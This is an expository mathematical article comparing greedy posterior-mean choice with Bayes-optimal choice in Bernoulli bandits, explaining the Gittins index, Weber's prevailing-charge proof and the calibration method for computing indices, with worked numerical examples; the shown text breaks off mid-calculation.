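# Posterior-mean choice versus Bayes-optimal choice in Bernoulli bandits with Beta beliefs, measured against the Gittins index

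## What is being chosen, and what does it mean to choose optimally?

In a multi-armed bandit problem, someone repeatedly chooses among several options with unknown payoffs, and sees only the payoff of the one chosen. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", so the options are called arms and each try is a pull. Each pull yields a payment and some evidence about the arm. Someone who wants a high total payment must decide how much to give up now for evidence that may improve later choices.

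Jacko (2019), in *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses*, traces the problem to Thompson, a Yale biostatistician who proposed in 1933 that doctors let early results, however limited, guide treatment before more came in. The mathematician Herbert Robbins posed it again in 1952, apparently without knowing of Thompson's work. Peter Whittle, who later worked on the problem, recalled that it exhausted so many Allied analysts during the war that someone suggested dropping it over Germany.

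### Arms and beliefs

In the Bernoulli bandit treated here, each arm has a fixed success probability θ that the decision-maker does not know. Each pull gives a reward of 1 with probability θ and 0 otherwise, and the decision-maker sees the result before choosing again. The arms are independent, so pulling one gives no information about the others.

The decision-maker does not know θ but has a belief about it, usually represented by a Beta distribution. Beta(α, β) has a density proportional to θ^(α−1) × (1−θ)^(β−1). With α = β = 1 the density is flat, so every value of θ between 0 and 1 is equally plausible. A success has probability θ, so Bayes' rule multiplies the density by θ, which raises the first exponent by one and gives Beta(α+1, β). A failure multiplies it by 1−θ and gives Beta(α, β+1). Learning therefore consists of adding 1 to either α or β after each pull. Their starting values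 act, as Jacko puts it, like pseudo-observations from before the first pull.

A Beta(α, β) belief has posterior mean μ = α/(α+β), which is the probability that the next pull succeeds, given everything seen so far. For a given mean, the larger the evidence count n = α+β, the less one more pull changes the mean. Beta(2, 1) and Beta(20, 10) both have a posterior mean of 2/3, but one failure lowers the first to 1/2 and the second only to about 0.65.

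On average, a pull leaves an arm's posterior mean unchanged. Under Beta(1, 1), the mean is 1/2, and a pull moves it to 2/3 or 1/3 with equal probability, so its expected value is still 1/2. A pull therefore has value beyond its immediate reward only if the decision-maker's later choices would depend on whether it succeeded or failed.

### How much the future counts

A reward t steps ahead has weight γ^t, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. An arm that paid 1 on every pull forever would be worth 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1−γ). This sum is also a rough guide to how many pulls matter: four at γ = 0.75, ten at 0.9 and a hundred at 0.99, although the pulls after that still carry about a third of the total weight. Discounting is equivalent to having the game stop after each pull with probability 1−γ, in which case 1/(1−γ) is the expected number of pulls.

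### Policies, and the best of them

A policy assigns an arm to every set of beliefs the decision-maker might come to hold. Its value is the total discounted reward it earns, averaged over the possible outcomes and over values of θ drawn for each arm from the starting beliefs. The Bayes-optimal policy is the one with the highest value. In *Multi-armed Bandit Models for the Optimal Design of Clinical Trials*, Villar, Bowden and Wason (2015) use this average as the objective when assigning patients to treatments.

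The calculation does not use the true values of θ. Under the decision-maker's current belief, the next pull of an arm succeeds with probability μ, and the result updates the belief to a new pair of counters. *The Gittins Index* (Scully and Terenin, 2025) therefore models each arm as a chain of states (α, β) with known transition probabilities. This turns a problem with unknown success probabilities into a planning problem with known probabilities, in which the states are beliefs.

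The value V of a set of beliefs b, assuming the best possible choices from then on, satisfies an equation due to Richard Bellman:

V(b) = max over arms k of { μₖ + γ [ μₖ V(b after a success on k) + (1−μₖ) V(b after a failure on k) ] }

The first μₖ is the expected reward from the pull itself. The bracketed term is the value of continuing with beliefs updated on the result.

The greedy rule keeps the first term and drops the bracket, so it always pulls the arm with the highest posterior mean. The textbook chapter *Exploration and Exploitation* gives an example that starts from flat beliefs, in which one arm has one win and no losses and the other has four wins and one loss. The beliefs are then Beta(2, 1) and Beta(5, 2), with posterior means of 0.667 and 0.714, so the greedy rule chooses the second arm. It does not take into account that the first mean rests on far less evidence.

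A greedy decision-maker updates its beliefs after every pull and uses the new means for the next choice but, when choosing, gives no credit for the information a pull might provide. This omission is sometimes harmless. If γ = 0, or if only one pull remains, the bracket vanishes and the greedy rule is optimal. It is also optimal in the small problem that *Exploration and Exploitation* solves in full, with two untried arms, two pulls and no discounting. The best plan there, which the greedy rule also follows, is to pull either arm, stay with it after a win and switch after a loss, for an expected total of 1.083.

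### The smallest case in which greed fails

Suppose γ = 0.75 and there are two arms. One is known to pay exactly 0.58 per pull, so pulling it gives no information. The other is untried, with belief Beta(1, 1) and posterior mean 0.50. Bellman studied this pairing of a known arm with an unknown one in 1956.

The greedy choice is the known arm, since 0.58 is more than 0.50. Pulling that arm provides no new evidence, so the beliefs never change and the greedy choice is the same on every pull. The expected total discounted reward is 0.58/(1−0.75) = 2.32.

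Now compare a plan with a single trial in it. Pull the untried arm once. After a success, stay with it for ever; after a failure, go to the known arm for ever. The trial itself pays 0.50 on average. A success, which has probability 1/2, leads to Beta(2, 1) and a posterior mean of 2/3, and staying is then worth (2/3)/0.25 = 2.667. A failure leads back to the known arm and its 2.32. Altogether:

0.50 + 0.75 × (½ × 2.667 + ½ × 2.32) = 2.37

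The trial's expected total payment is 0.05 higher. Its first pull pays 0.08 less on average than the known arm would. Half the time that pull is a success, and every later pull then pays 0.087 more on average than the known arm would. The later pulls have a combined weight of 0.75 + 0.75² + … = 3, so the expected gain is ½ × 0.087 × 3 = 0.13, against a loss of 0.08 on the first pull.

Trying the untried arm helps only if later choices depend on the result. Pulling it forever, whatever the results, gives 2.00, and pulling it once and then leaving regardless gives 2.24. Both are less than the 2.32 from the greedy choice.

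The plan worth 2.37 can be improved, because it ignores evidence after the first pull. If the decision-maker also leaves when the second pull fails, and otherwise stays for good, the value rises to 2.40. Further refinements of this sort can only help, so the Bayes-optimal policy achieves at least 2.40 here.

At γ = 0.5, the greedy choice is optimal because later pulls count for less. Their combined weight falls from 3 to 1, so the expected gain from the single trial shrinks to 0.043, while the trial still gives up 0.08 in expected reward on the first pull. The known arm is then worth 1.16 and the trial plan about 1.12. Even if the second pull of the untried arm revealed its θ exactly, trying that arm would be worth less than 1.14, so no cleverer plan makes the trial worthwhile.

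### A different aim: low regret whatever the truth

Much of the bandit literature instead judges a policy by its regret when the success probabilities are fixed. Regret over T pulls is T times the highest θ minus the expected total reward. A policy does well if its regret per pull shrinks towards zero as T grows for every possible set of probabilities, so this standard uses no prior and no averaging over θ. Villar and colleagues point out that such a guarantee requires the decision-maker to keep returning to every arm indefinitely, including arms that look bad.

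A Bayes-optimal policy need not do that, and in the example it does not. After one failure, the belief about the unknown arm is Beta(1, 2), with posterior mean 1/3. Even if one more pull would reveal θ exactly, pulling would be worth only about 2.15, less than the 2.32 from the known arm, so the optimal choice is to switch to the known arm permanently. But if the unknown arm's true θ is 0.9, the first pull has a one-in-ten chance of failing. The decision-maker then loses an average of 0.32 per pull relative to the better arm for the rest of the game, so average regret does not fall to zero.

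This is a failure by the regret standard but a loss worth accepting by the Bayesian one, because after a failed pull the arm has only about an 18 per cent chance of beating 0.58, and pulls far in the future carry almost no weight. Jacko describes the disagreement as one between schools of research. In the tradition of Robbins, eventually finding the better arm takes priority over earnings along the way. In the traditions of John Gittins and Donald Berry, the two trade off at a rate determined by the discount factor or the number of remaining pulls. Both aims seem reasonable. A regret guarantee holds for any θ and needs no prior. A Bayes-optimal policy has the highest average reward for someone willing to act on their prior, but it may do poorly for values of θ that the prior made unlikely.

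### Why not simply compute the optimum?

Bellman's equation can be solved approximately by working backwards from a last pull, where the greedy choice is correct, through every set of beliefs one could hold. The discounted problem has no last pull, but stopping at a horizon T introduces an error in the value of at most γ^T/(1−γ), which is about 0.0003 for γ = 0.9 and T = 100.

The difficulty is the number of beliefs. After t pulls of K arms, the beliefs depend only on how many successes and failures each arm has had. That makes 2K counts that add up to t. Splitting t pulls among 2K counts amounts to placing 2K−1 dividers in a row of t+2K−1 positions, so the number of possible belief states is the binomial coefficient C(t+2K−1, 2K−1). For three arms and 100 pulls it is C(105, 5) = 96,560,646. (This already profits from the fact that order does not matter. The number of distinct histories,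 each pull with its outcome, is 6^100, or about 6.5 × 10^77.)

| Arms | Belief states after 100 pulls | Belief states after 1,000 pulls |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 176,851 | 167,668,501 |
| 3 | 96,560,646 | 8.5 × 10^12 |
| 5 | 4.3 × 10^12 | 2.9 × 10^21 |
| 10 | 4.9 × 10^21 | 9.9 × 10^39 |

The backward calculation also has to visit the states at every earlier step, which brings the total for three arms and 100 pulls to 1.7 billion. Jacko (2019), in *BinaryBandit*, describes a program that solves the undiscounted two-armed problem exactly for a horizon of about 1,000, which involves some 42 billion states, in a few minutes on an ordinary computer. With 32 gigabytes of memory, the program reached a horizon of 4,440, whereas most earlier published work had stopped at 240 or below. Exact solutions are therefore practical for two arms, and for three arms over a modest horizon. Villar and colleagues'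 claim that the intractability is already evident with three arms at γ = 0.9 now looks too strong.

The main obstacle is the number of arms. *Ranking and Selection as Stochastic Control* (2017) states that the number of belief states grows only polynomially in the number of pulls t when the number of arms is fixed, but exponentially when arms and pulls increase together. A discount factor near 1 adds to the problem because it requires a longer horizon. At γ = 0.99, a cut-off at 100 pulls would ignore more than a third of the total weight, and by 1,000 pulls even three arms have trillions of belief states. Gittins and Jones found in 1974 that, for independent arms with geometric discounting, the Bayes-optimal pull can be identified without the joint table, using a single number computed separately for each arm, the Gittins index.

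## What is the Gittins index, and why is the arm with the highest one the right choice?

The Gittins index of an arm is the certain payment per pull that a decision-maker would find exactly as attractive as the uncertain arm, taking into account what they could learn by pulling the arm and their freedom to stop. Scully and Terenin describe the general idea as comparing each uncertain option with an equivalent certain one. The index depends only on the belief about that arm and on the discount factor γ.

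### The equivalent certain payment

Suppose one arm is uncertain and the other is known to pay p on every pull. Weber points out in his lecture slides, *Multi-armed Bandits and the Gittins Index Theorem*, that a player who switches from the uncertain arm to the known one should never switch back, because pulling the known arm doesn't change the player's beliefs. The problem is therefore to decide how long to pull the uncertain arm before switching permanently to the known one.

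Retiring at once is worth p/(1−γ). The alternative is to pull the uncertain arm at least once and then retire at the best moment, if ever. At p = 0 this alternative cannot be worse than retiring at once, and at p = 1 it cannot be better. Both values rise with p, but the value of retiring at once rises faster, because pulling first delays collecting p until at least the second step. The two values therefore cross at a single p, which is the Gittins index ν. Pulling the uncertain arm is better than retiring at once when the known arm's reward p is below ν, and worse when it is above.

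### The best average reward

A second definition of the index does not need the known arm. It uses stopping rules, which determine when to leave an arm using only the results so far. Weber illustrates this restriction with a rhyme by David Kendall, in which the advice for making toast is to wait until it smokes and then take seven seconds off. Nobody can follow that rule, because it requires knowing seven seconds in advance that the toast will smoke.

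Suppose a rule makes τ pulls before leaving, where τ is at least 1 and may depend on the results. Two quantities describe the rule:

R = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ^(τ−1) r_(τ−1) ], the expected discounted reward up to leaving

D = E[ 1 + γ + … + γ^(τ−1) ], the expected discounted time up to leaving

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards of successive pulls, and D is the number of pulls, weighted the same way R weights the rewards. The index is the largest value of R/D that any stopping rule achieves. Makowski, Piotrowski and Cieśliński (2026) give both definitions in *The Gittins Index for a Transparent One-Armed Bandit* and interpret the ratio as a discounted average reward up to the best moment to stop.

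It takes one line of algebra to see that the definitions agree. The weights of all pulls, now and later, add up to 1/(1−γ). A decision-maker who follows a stopping rule and then retires gets R from the uncertain arm and collects p on the remaining weight:

R + p × [ 1/(1−γ) − D ]

Retiring at once gives p/(1−γ). Pulling the uncertain arm under a stopping rule before retiring adds R − pD, which is positive exactly when R/D is greater than p. So the uncertain arm is worth pulling when p is below the largest R/D over all stopping rules, and the decision-maker is indifferent when p equals it.

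The earlier example illustrates both definitions. It had an untried arm with belief Beta(1, 1), a known arm paying 0.58 and γ = 0.75, and retiring at once was worth 2.32.

| Rule for the untried arm | R | D | R/D | Value with the 0.58 arm to retire to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pull once, then leave | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 2.24 |
| Never leave | 2.00 | 4.00 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| Leave if the first pull fails, otherwise stay for good | 1.50 | 2.50 | 0.60 | 2.37 |
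| Leave if either of the first two pulls fails, otherwise stay for good | 1.31 | 2.13 | 0.618 | 2.40 |

A rule is worth more than 2.32 exactly when its ratio is above 0.58. Better rules raise the ratio only slightly, to about 0.62, so that is the index of an untried arm at this discount factor. A known arm paying 0.65 would be the better choice from the start.

For a single pull, shown in the first row, R/D is the posterior mean μ, the quantity the greedy rule maximizes. The index ν is the maximum of R/D over all stopping rules, including stopping after one pull, so it is never below μ. The difference ν − μ is the learning component.

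The best stopping rule is to stay with an arm until its index falls below its value at the start. Chakravorty and Mahajan (2014) base their algorithms on this rule in *Multi-Armed Bandits, Gittins Index, and Its Calculation*. As long as the arm's current index is above the starting one, some continuation has an average reward high enough to raise the overall average. Once the current index is lower, every continuation lowers the average.

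### The theorem

The theorem holds under five assumptions.

1. The arms are independent. Results from one arm carry no information about another, and the reward from a pull depends only on the state of the arm pulled.
2. An arm that nobody pulls stays exactly as it is.
3. Each step allows one pull, and changing arms costs nothing.
4. Discounting is geometric: a reward t steps ahead has weight γ^t, with the same γ for every arm.
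5. There is no end date.

Under these assumptions, always pulling an arm with the highest current Gittins index maximizes the expected total discounted reward from any starting beliefs. If several arms tie, any of them is optimal. A Bernoulli bandit with independent Beta beliefs meets the first two assumptions because the belief about an arm changes only when a pull of that arm produces a result. Villar and colleagues state the theorem more generally, for any arm with a finite or countable set of states that moves at random from state to state when pulled.

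At γ = 0.9, Weber tabulates an index of 0.5163 for the belief Beta(2, 3) and 0.5156 for Beta(6, 7). The posterior means are 0.40 and 0.46, so the optimal choice, by a hair, is the arm that is less likely to pay on the next pull. (The slide prints the means as 0.43 and 0.47, which is what one gets by adding a flat prior a second time. Their order is the same either way.)

Planning problems rarely have such a simple solution. A choice made now may close off later options, so one normally has to work backwards from the end. Chakravorty and Mahajan, following Gittins, explain that this problem is an exception because no choice in it is irrevocable. If the decision-maker passes over an arm, it stays in the same state and can be chosen later, so the only loss is the delay.

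### Why the theorem needs a proof

Both definitions compare an uncertain arm with a guaranteed payment, so it is not obvious that the resulting numbers also rank two uncertain arms against each other. When a player switches from one uncertain arm to another, the fallback is no longer a guaranteed payment, because the player can learn from the new arm and may later leave it too.

In lecture slides, Kleinberg reduces the gap to a single principle: if an arm is the right choice from some set, it remains the right choice after other arms are removed. Suppose this is true, and let the two highest indices among several uncertain arms be 0.70 and 0.60. Add a known arm with mean reward 0.65. By the definition of the index, the 0.70 arm beats the known arm when only those two are available, and the known arm likewise beats each of the other uncertain arms. If the known arm were the right choice from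 the whole set, the principle would make it right against the 0.70 arm alone, which it is not. If one of the other uncertain arms were the right choice, it would have to beat the known arm alone, which it does not. The 0.70 arm is therefore the right choice from the whole set, and by the principle it remains so when the known arm is removed.

The theorem would follow from this principle, but Kleinberg remarks that no direct proof of the principle is known, although it looks natural. The existing proofs of the theorem use other arguments.

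### The proof by prevailing charges

*On the Gittins Index for Multiarmed Bandits* (Weber, 1992) gives a simple proof that the arm with the highest index is the right choice. In the proof, a casino charges a gambler a fee for every pull. Weber shows that no policy can earn more than it pays in fees, and then finds the policy that pays the most in fees while still breaking even.

Suppose a casino charges a gambler a fixed fee c for each pull of a single arm. The gambler keeps the rewards and may stop at any time. Under a given stopping rule the expected discounted profit is R − cD, the same expression as in the comparison of the two definitions, with the fee in place of the known payment. The best achievable expected profit from at least one pull is therefore positive if c is below the index, zero if c equals it and negative if c is above it. Weber calls the fee at which this profit is zero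 the fair charge. It equals the Gittins index and is the most the gambler would pay per pull to continue for at least one more step.

This is easy to check for an arm that one pull reveals completely. Suppose its success probability is either 1 or 0, with equal chances, and γ = 0.9. (This is not a Beta belief, but the proof does not need one.) The sensible rule is to pull once, then stay forever after a success and leave after a failure. All the pulls after the first have a combined weight of 9, so R = 0.5 + ½ × 9 = 5 and D = 1 + ½ × 9 = 5.5. The fair charge is 5/5.5, or about 0.909. At that charge, the gambler loses 0.409 on average on the first pull. Half the time the arm turns out to be good and yields a profit of 0.091 on every later pull. Averaged over both cases and discounted to the first pull, the later profit is ½ × 9 × 0.091, or about 0.409, which cancels the loss.

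Next, suppose the casino sometimes lowers the fee but never raises it. When bad results push the fair charge below the current fee, the gambler would stop, so the casino lowers the fee to the new fair charge, which makes one more pull just acceptable. When good results raise the fair charge, the casino leaves the fee unchanged. In the example, a failure cuts the fee to 0, while a success raises the fair charge to 1 and leaves the fee at 0.909. This fee is called the prevailing charge, and it always equals the lowest fair charge the arm has had so far.

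#### No policy earns more than it pays

A gambler who plays a single arm without a break cannot expect a profit from this scheme. His play divides into phases, with a new phase starting each time the fee falls. Within a phase the fee is constant and equals the fair charge at the start of that phase, so by definition no stopping rule has a positive expected profit. Each phase therefore has an expected profit of zero or less, and so does the whole play. The total is exactly zero if the gambler stops only at the end of a phase, when the fair charge has just dropped below the fee. If he stops mid-phase, he may have paid fees to learn about the arm in early pulls and then not used what he learned.

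This step of the proof needs the assumption that there is no end date. The fair charge is calculated for a gambler who may stay as long as he likes. A closing time could interrupt a phase before later winnings made up for the early losses, and the break-even result would then fail.

With several arms, the gambler can interrupt play on one arm to pull another. Three of the assumptions together ensure that an interruption cannot turn a fair game into a profitable one. The interrupted arm does not change during the break, and results from the other arms give no information about it. Because discounting is geometric, a break of d steps multiplies the weight of every later pull of that arm by the same factor, γ^d. Multiplying all later profits by 0.9 has the same effect on the expected total as quitting at that point with probability 0.1, and no rule for when to quit gives a positive expected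 profit in a fair game. In the all-or-nothing example, a one-step break after the first success cuts the later gain from 0.409 to 0.368, leaving the gambler 0.041 behind.

So for every policy over any number of independent arms, the expected discounted reward is at most the expected discounted sum of the prevailing charges the policy pays.

#### Paying the highest charges first

To find how large the sum of charges can be, we can picture each arm's results as a stack of cards, one card per pull. Because the arms are independent and an unpulled arm does not change, a policy only chooses which stack to draw from next and cannot affect the results on the cards. Each card has a prevailing charge, which depends only on the cards above it in its own stack.

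Here are two made-up stacks of four cards each.

| Pull of the arm | Arm A: fair charge | Arm A: prevailing charge | Arm B: fair charge | Arm B: prevailing charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 2nd | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 3rd | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| 4th | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Suppose that the gambler makes all eight pulls, with γ = 0.9. The order changes the discounted total of the charges:

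| Order of pulls | Charges paid | Discounted total |
|---|---|---|
| Highest charge first: B A A B B A A B | 0.80, 0.70, 0.70, 0.60, 0.60, 0.50, 0.40, 0.30 | 3.479 |
| Alternating: B A B A B A B A | 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.70, 0.60, 0.50, 0.30, 0.40 | 3.466 |
| All of B, then all of A | 0.80, 0.60, 0.60, 0.30, 0.70, 0.70, 0.50, 0.40 | 3.374 |
| All of A, then all of B | 0.70, 0.70, 0.50, 0.40, 0.80, 0.60, 0.60, 0.30 | 3.368 |

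Descending order is best because earlier charges have more weight. The alternating order puts a charge of 0.60 third, with weight 0.81, and a charge of 0.70 fourth, with weight 0.729. Swapping them raises the weighted total by 0.10 × (0.81 − 0.729), or about 0.008. Whenever a smaller charge comes directly before a larger one, swapping the two raises the total in the same way.

The gambler can take the prevailing charges in fully sorted order only because they never rise within a stack, so the largest remaining charge is always on top of one of the stacks. Fair charges can rise within a stack, so they can't always be taken in sorted order. For example, B's third card, at 0.66, lies under a card at 0.60, which the gambler must take first. The sorting also assumes one pull at a time. If every step required pulls of two different arms, the two highest charges might lie in the same stack, and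 the gambler could not pay both at once.

#### The index policy reaches the bound

It remains to show that pulling the arm with the highest index produces this descending order and also breaks even. In the example, the policy does take the charges in descending order. It begins with B, whose index of 0.80 is the highest. That pull lowers B's index to 0.60, so the policy turns to A at 0.70. A's index then rises to 0.78, and the policy stays with A until its index drops to 0.50. B's next two charges are both 0.60, and its index rises to 0.66 between them, so the policy pulls B twice before moving on to A's 0.50 and 0.40 and finally to B's 0.30.

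In general, the arm with the highest index also has the highest prevailing charge. An arm's index is never below its prevailing charge, and the policy leaves an arm only after its index has fallen to a new low, so the two are equal for every waiting arm. The arm in play may have an index above its charge, but that only strengthens the case for staying with it. Since the policy leaves each arm only at the end of a phase, it breaks even on all of them.

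Putting this together:

reward of any policy ≤ charges that policy pays ≤ charges paid in descending order = reward of the index policy

All quantities are expected discounted totals, and the chain proves the theorem. It also gives the value of the optimal policy, which the index alone does not. That value is the expected discounted sum of all the prevailing charges, merged in descending order. Weber used this insight to prove that the optimal value is also a submodular function of the set of available arms, meaning that an extra arm adds no more to a large collection than to a smaller one contained in it.

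### From Bellman to the short proofs

Chakravorty and Mahajan trace the discounted approach back to Bellman's 1956 study of a known and an unknown arm. With more than one uncertain arm, the problem had a reputation as hopeless. Peter Whittle liked to tell of a well-known colleague who was asked what he would say if told someone had solved it, and who replied that it was "not of such a nature that it can be solved".

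By then John Gittins and David Jones had done so. According to Weber, they read their paper at the European Meeting of Statisticians in Budapest in 1972, and it appeared in print in 1974. They called their number a dynamic allocation index. In 1979 Gittins published a broader treatment that also covered scheduling jobs on a machine. His own proof, an interchange argument, swaps two stretches of pulls in a policy and shows that moving the stretch with the higher index forward never lowers the total.

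The economist Martin Weitzman reached a closely related result in the same year, for a problem known as Pandora's box. Each closed box holds a random prize and costs something to open, and the searcher can keep only one prize at the end. Scully and Terenin give an example in which the searcher already has a prize of 10. One box contains 14 or nothing with equal chances, a second contains 18 with a chance of one in five and otherwise nothing, and each costs 1 to open. A box's index is the prize in hand at which opening the box stops being worthwhile. The index is 12 for the first box and 13 for the second, so the searcher should open the second box before the first. A searcher who looks only one box ahead would start with the first box, which has the higher expected gain if no other box can be opened, and would get 11.3 on average instead of 11.4. Weber rewrites the problem as a bandit in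 which an arm's first pull gives the opening cost as a negative reward.

Whittle's 1980 proof adds a retirement option to the full problem, letting the decision-maker take a lump sum M at any time and stop for good. A small increase in M raises the problem's value by that increase times the expected discount factor at retirement. With several arms, the time until retirement is the sum of the times spent on each arm. Because the arms are independent, the expected discount factor is the product of the factors for the separate arms, which let Whittle build the value of the joint problem from one-armed problems.

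Many more proofs followed, and Weber lists 21 entries after Gittins, from 1979 to 2003. In *A Short Proof of the Gittins Index Theorem*, Tsitsiklis (1994) gave an elementary proof for arms with finitely many states whose pulls may take varying amounts of time. He finds the state with the highest reward rate, shows that an arm in that state should always be pulled, folds that state into the ones that lead to it, and repeats with one state fewer. A Beta belief can take infinitely many values, so the proof does not directly cover Bernoulli arms, but capping the evidence count gives an approximation as close as one likes.

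*Four proofs of Gittins' multiarmed bandit theorem* (Frostig and Weiss, 2016) presents the interchange proof, Whittle's proof, Weber's proof, and a fourth by Bertsimas and Niño-Mora, which describes the set of all performances that policies can achieve and optimises over it. In his course notes for lecture 7 (2014), Weber calls the prevailing-charge argument the simplest way to prove the theorem. It takes two pages in his 1992 paper.

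### One calculation per arm

The index avoids the joint table of beliefs, whose size made exact solution impractical for more than a few arms. Chakravorty and Mahajan explain that if each of n arms can be in m states, the index requires solving n separate problems of m states each instead of one problem of m^n states.

For Bernoulli arms the saving is greater still, because all arms with Beta beliefs share the same states, so one table of indices, with an entry for each pair (α, β), works for every arm. Villar and colleagues put the number of calculations for a horizon of T pulls at about ½(T−1)(T−2), which is 4,851 for T = 100, for any number of arms. The joint calculation for three arms over 100 pulls had 1.7 billion states. This comparison somewhat understates the work needed for the index, since finding an index to several decimal places takes repeated passes through an arm's possible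 beliefs, but even a few thousand passes would leave the total far below a billion.

The table is also easy to use. Each pull changes the belief about only one arm, so the decision-maker looks up only one new index before the next choice. The decision-maker also does not need to know in advance how many arms there will be. As Villar and colleagues note, a new treatment can join a clinical trial halfway through, and doctors need only look up its index and compare it with the others.

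## How is the index computed for a Beta belief?

The definition of the index as a break-even payment suggests a way to compute it. We set a trial payment p for the known arm, check whether pulling the uncertain arm beats retiring to the known one at once, and adjust p until the two options are equally good. As Scully and Terenin point out, an arm with a Beta belief has infinitely many states and no final one, so this comparison needs a cut-off after a fixed number of pulls, as the joint calculation did.

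Edwards (2019) describes the full method, called calibration, in *Practical Calculation of Gittins Indices for Multi-armed Bandits*, partly to answer complaints that the index is too hard to compute to be useful. For Bernoulli arms, a dozen lines of code are enough.

### The recursion, the cut-off and the search

Let W(α, β) be the extra reward that a decision-maker with belief Beta(α, β) can expect, with the best possible play, compared with retiring at once. Retiring has W = 0 by definition. A pull pays μ on average where the known arm would have paid p, and it leads to one of two new beliefs:

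W(α, β) = max { 0, μ − p + γ [ μ W(α+1, β) + (1−μ) W(α, β+1) ] }

This is Bellman's equation for one uncertain and one known arm, with the value of retiring, p/(1−γ), subtracted throughout. W is positive when p is below the index and zero otherwise.

To cut off the calculation, suppose that after N pulls the decision-maker must either stay with the arm for good or retire for good. Staying is worth (μ − p)/(1−γ), where μ is the posterior mean at that point, so the last layer of beliefs has W = max(μ − p, 0)/(1−γ). That layer contains N+1 beliefs, and the whole calculation covers (N+1)(N+2)/2, or 20,301 for N = 200.

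Write W(t, s) for the value after t pulls of which s succeeded, and n = α+β for the evidence count at the start. To find the index of Beta(α, β) to within ε:

1. Set low = α/n and high = 1. The index lies between them.
2. Set p to the midpoint of low and high.
3. For s = 0 to N, set W(N, s) = max( (α+s)/(n+N) − p, 0 ) / (1−γ).
4. For t = N−1 down to 0, and for s = 0 to t, set m = (α+s)/(n+t) and W(t, s) = max( 0, m − p + γ [ m W(t+1, s+1) + (1−m) W(t+1, s) ] ).
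5. If W(0, 0) is positive, the index is above p, so set low = p. Otherwise set high = p.
6. Repeat from step 2 until high − low is less than ε, then return the midpoint.

Each round halves the interval. Starting from an interval of width 1, it takes 14 rounds to reach an accuracy of 0.0001.

In Edwards's paper, the formula for the last layer has an extra factor γ^N, which is correct only if every value is discounted back to the first pull, as in the package's code, *R/bmab.R*. The recursion above discounts once per step, so adding this factor would discount the last layer twice.

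### Why the cut-off does little harm

The cut-off can only make the index too low, because it restricts what the decision-maker may do. *A Sampling-Based Method for Gittins Index Approximation* (2023) proves that for Bernoulli arms the shortfall is at most γ^N/(1−γ^N). The proof uses a stricter cut-off, which forces the decision-maker to leave the arm after N pulls, so the bound also holds here. It can be used to choose an N that guarantees any desired accuracy. At γ = 0.8, for example, N = 35 guarantees an error below 0.0005.

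The actual error is much smaller, and Edwards explains why. If retiring is the right choice after N pulls, the last layer's value of zero is exact. If staying is right, the decision-maker has already seen N results, so the posterior mean is close to the true success probability and further results would seldom change the choice. If the mean is slightly below p but a few more pulls are still worthwhile, the last layer misses only a little value, because further results would change a belief based on N results very little. Any remaining error has weight γ^N.

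Edwards measured the error for an untried arm by comparing each cut-off with N = 2,000:

| Cut-off N | γ = 0.9: proven limit | γ = 0.9: measured | γ = 0.99: proven limit | γ = 0.99: measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.138 | 0.0083 | above 1 | 0.0374 |
| 60 | 0.0018 | 0.0001 | above 1 | 0.0283 |
| 200 | below 0.00001 | 0 | 0.155 | 0.0056 |
| 400 | below 0.00001 | 0 | 0.018 | 0.0007 |
| 800 | below 0.00001 | 0 | 0.0003 | 0.00001 |

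Even these measured errors look too large for the last layer described above. At γ = 0.9, computing the recursion by hand with N = 4 gives 0.6974 for an untried arm. *Computing Optimal Sequential Allocation Rules In Clinical Trials* (Katehakis and Derman, 1985) gives 0.7028, a difference of less than 0.0055, and a deeper cut-off can only come closer. The error at N = 20 therefore cannot be 0.0083. The test probably used a cruder last layer, so its figures are best read as conservative. They still show that the required depth depends mostly on γ. A few dozen steps are plenty at 0.9, but 0.99 may need several hundred.

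### Bounds from one pull

With N = 1 the recursion can be solved in closed form. The decision-maker pulls once and then commits. Let H = γ/(1−γ) be the combined weight of all pulls after the first, and let μ⁺ = (α+1)/(n+1) be the posterior mean after a success. A failure lowers the mean, so for any p above μ the decision-maker retires after a failure and stays after a success if μ⁺ is above p. The break-even payment solves

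μ − p + Hμ(μ⁺ − p) = 0, which gives p = (μ + Hμμ⁺)/(1 + Hμ)

This is a weighted average of the current mean and the mean after a success, with weights 1 and Hμ, so it lies between the two, as the derivation assumed. Edwards calls it the knowledge gradient index. It is the ratio R/D for one stopping rule, to leave if the first pull fails and otherwise stay for good, so it cannot exceed the Gittins index.

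For an upper bound, make the decision-maker better informed than is possible. Suppose that the first pull reveals θ exactly. From then on the decision-maker earns the larger of θ and p on every pull, and no policy that has to learn from results can do better than that. The break-even payment is then the solution of

μ − p + H × E[ max(θ − p, 0) ] = 0

where the average is over the current belief about θ. The left side falls as p rises, so there is one solution, and bisection finds it quickly.

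For an untried arm at γ = 0.75, H = 3 and the lower bound is (0.5 + 3 × 0.5 × 2/3)/(1 + 1.5) = 1.5/2.5 = 0.6. Under a flat belief, the average of max(θ − p, 0) is (1−p)²/2, so the upper bound is the solution of 0.5 − p + 1.5(1−p)² = 0 between 0 and 1, which is p = 2/3. The tabulated index, 0.6211, lies between the two bounds.

The code in *R/bmab.R* tightens the upper bound without extra computation. Chakravorty and Mahajan cite Bellman's result that a failure always lowers the index and a success always raises it. When the known arm's expected reward per pull equals the index of the current belief, retiring after a failure is therefore optimal, and the imaginary revelation is needed only after a success. For the untried arm, this changes the equation to p³ − 5p + 3 = 0 and lowers the bound from 0.667 to 0.657. Edwards's program starts its search from the lower and upper bounds, here 0.600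 and 0.657, and reaches an accuracy of 0.0001 in ten rounds instead of 14.

The one-pull bounds are loose at high discount factors. At γ = 0.99 they put the index of an untried arm between 0.663 and 0.909, and the tabulated value is 0.870. The lower bound is further off because it comes from a plan that commits after one result, which gives up most of the information that a hundred or so later pulls could provide.

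### The same arm, a few steps deeper

Two steps of lookahead at γ = 0.75 can still be done by hand. Suppose p is a little above 0.6. After two pulls, the only belief worth staying with is Beta(3, 1), which has mean 0.75, so W(3, 1) = 4(0.75 − p). One step back, after a single success:

W(2, 1) = 2/3 − p + 0.75 × 2/3 × 4(0.75 − p) = 13/6 − 3p

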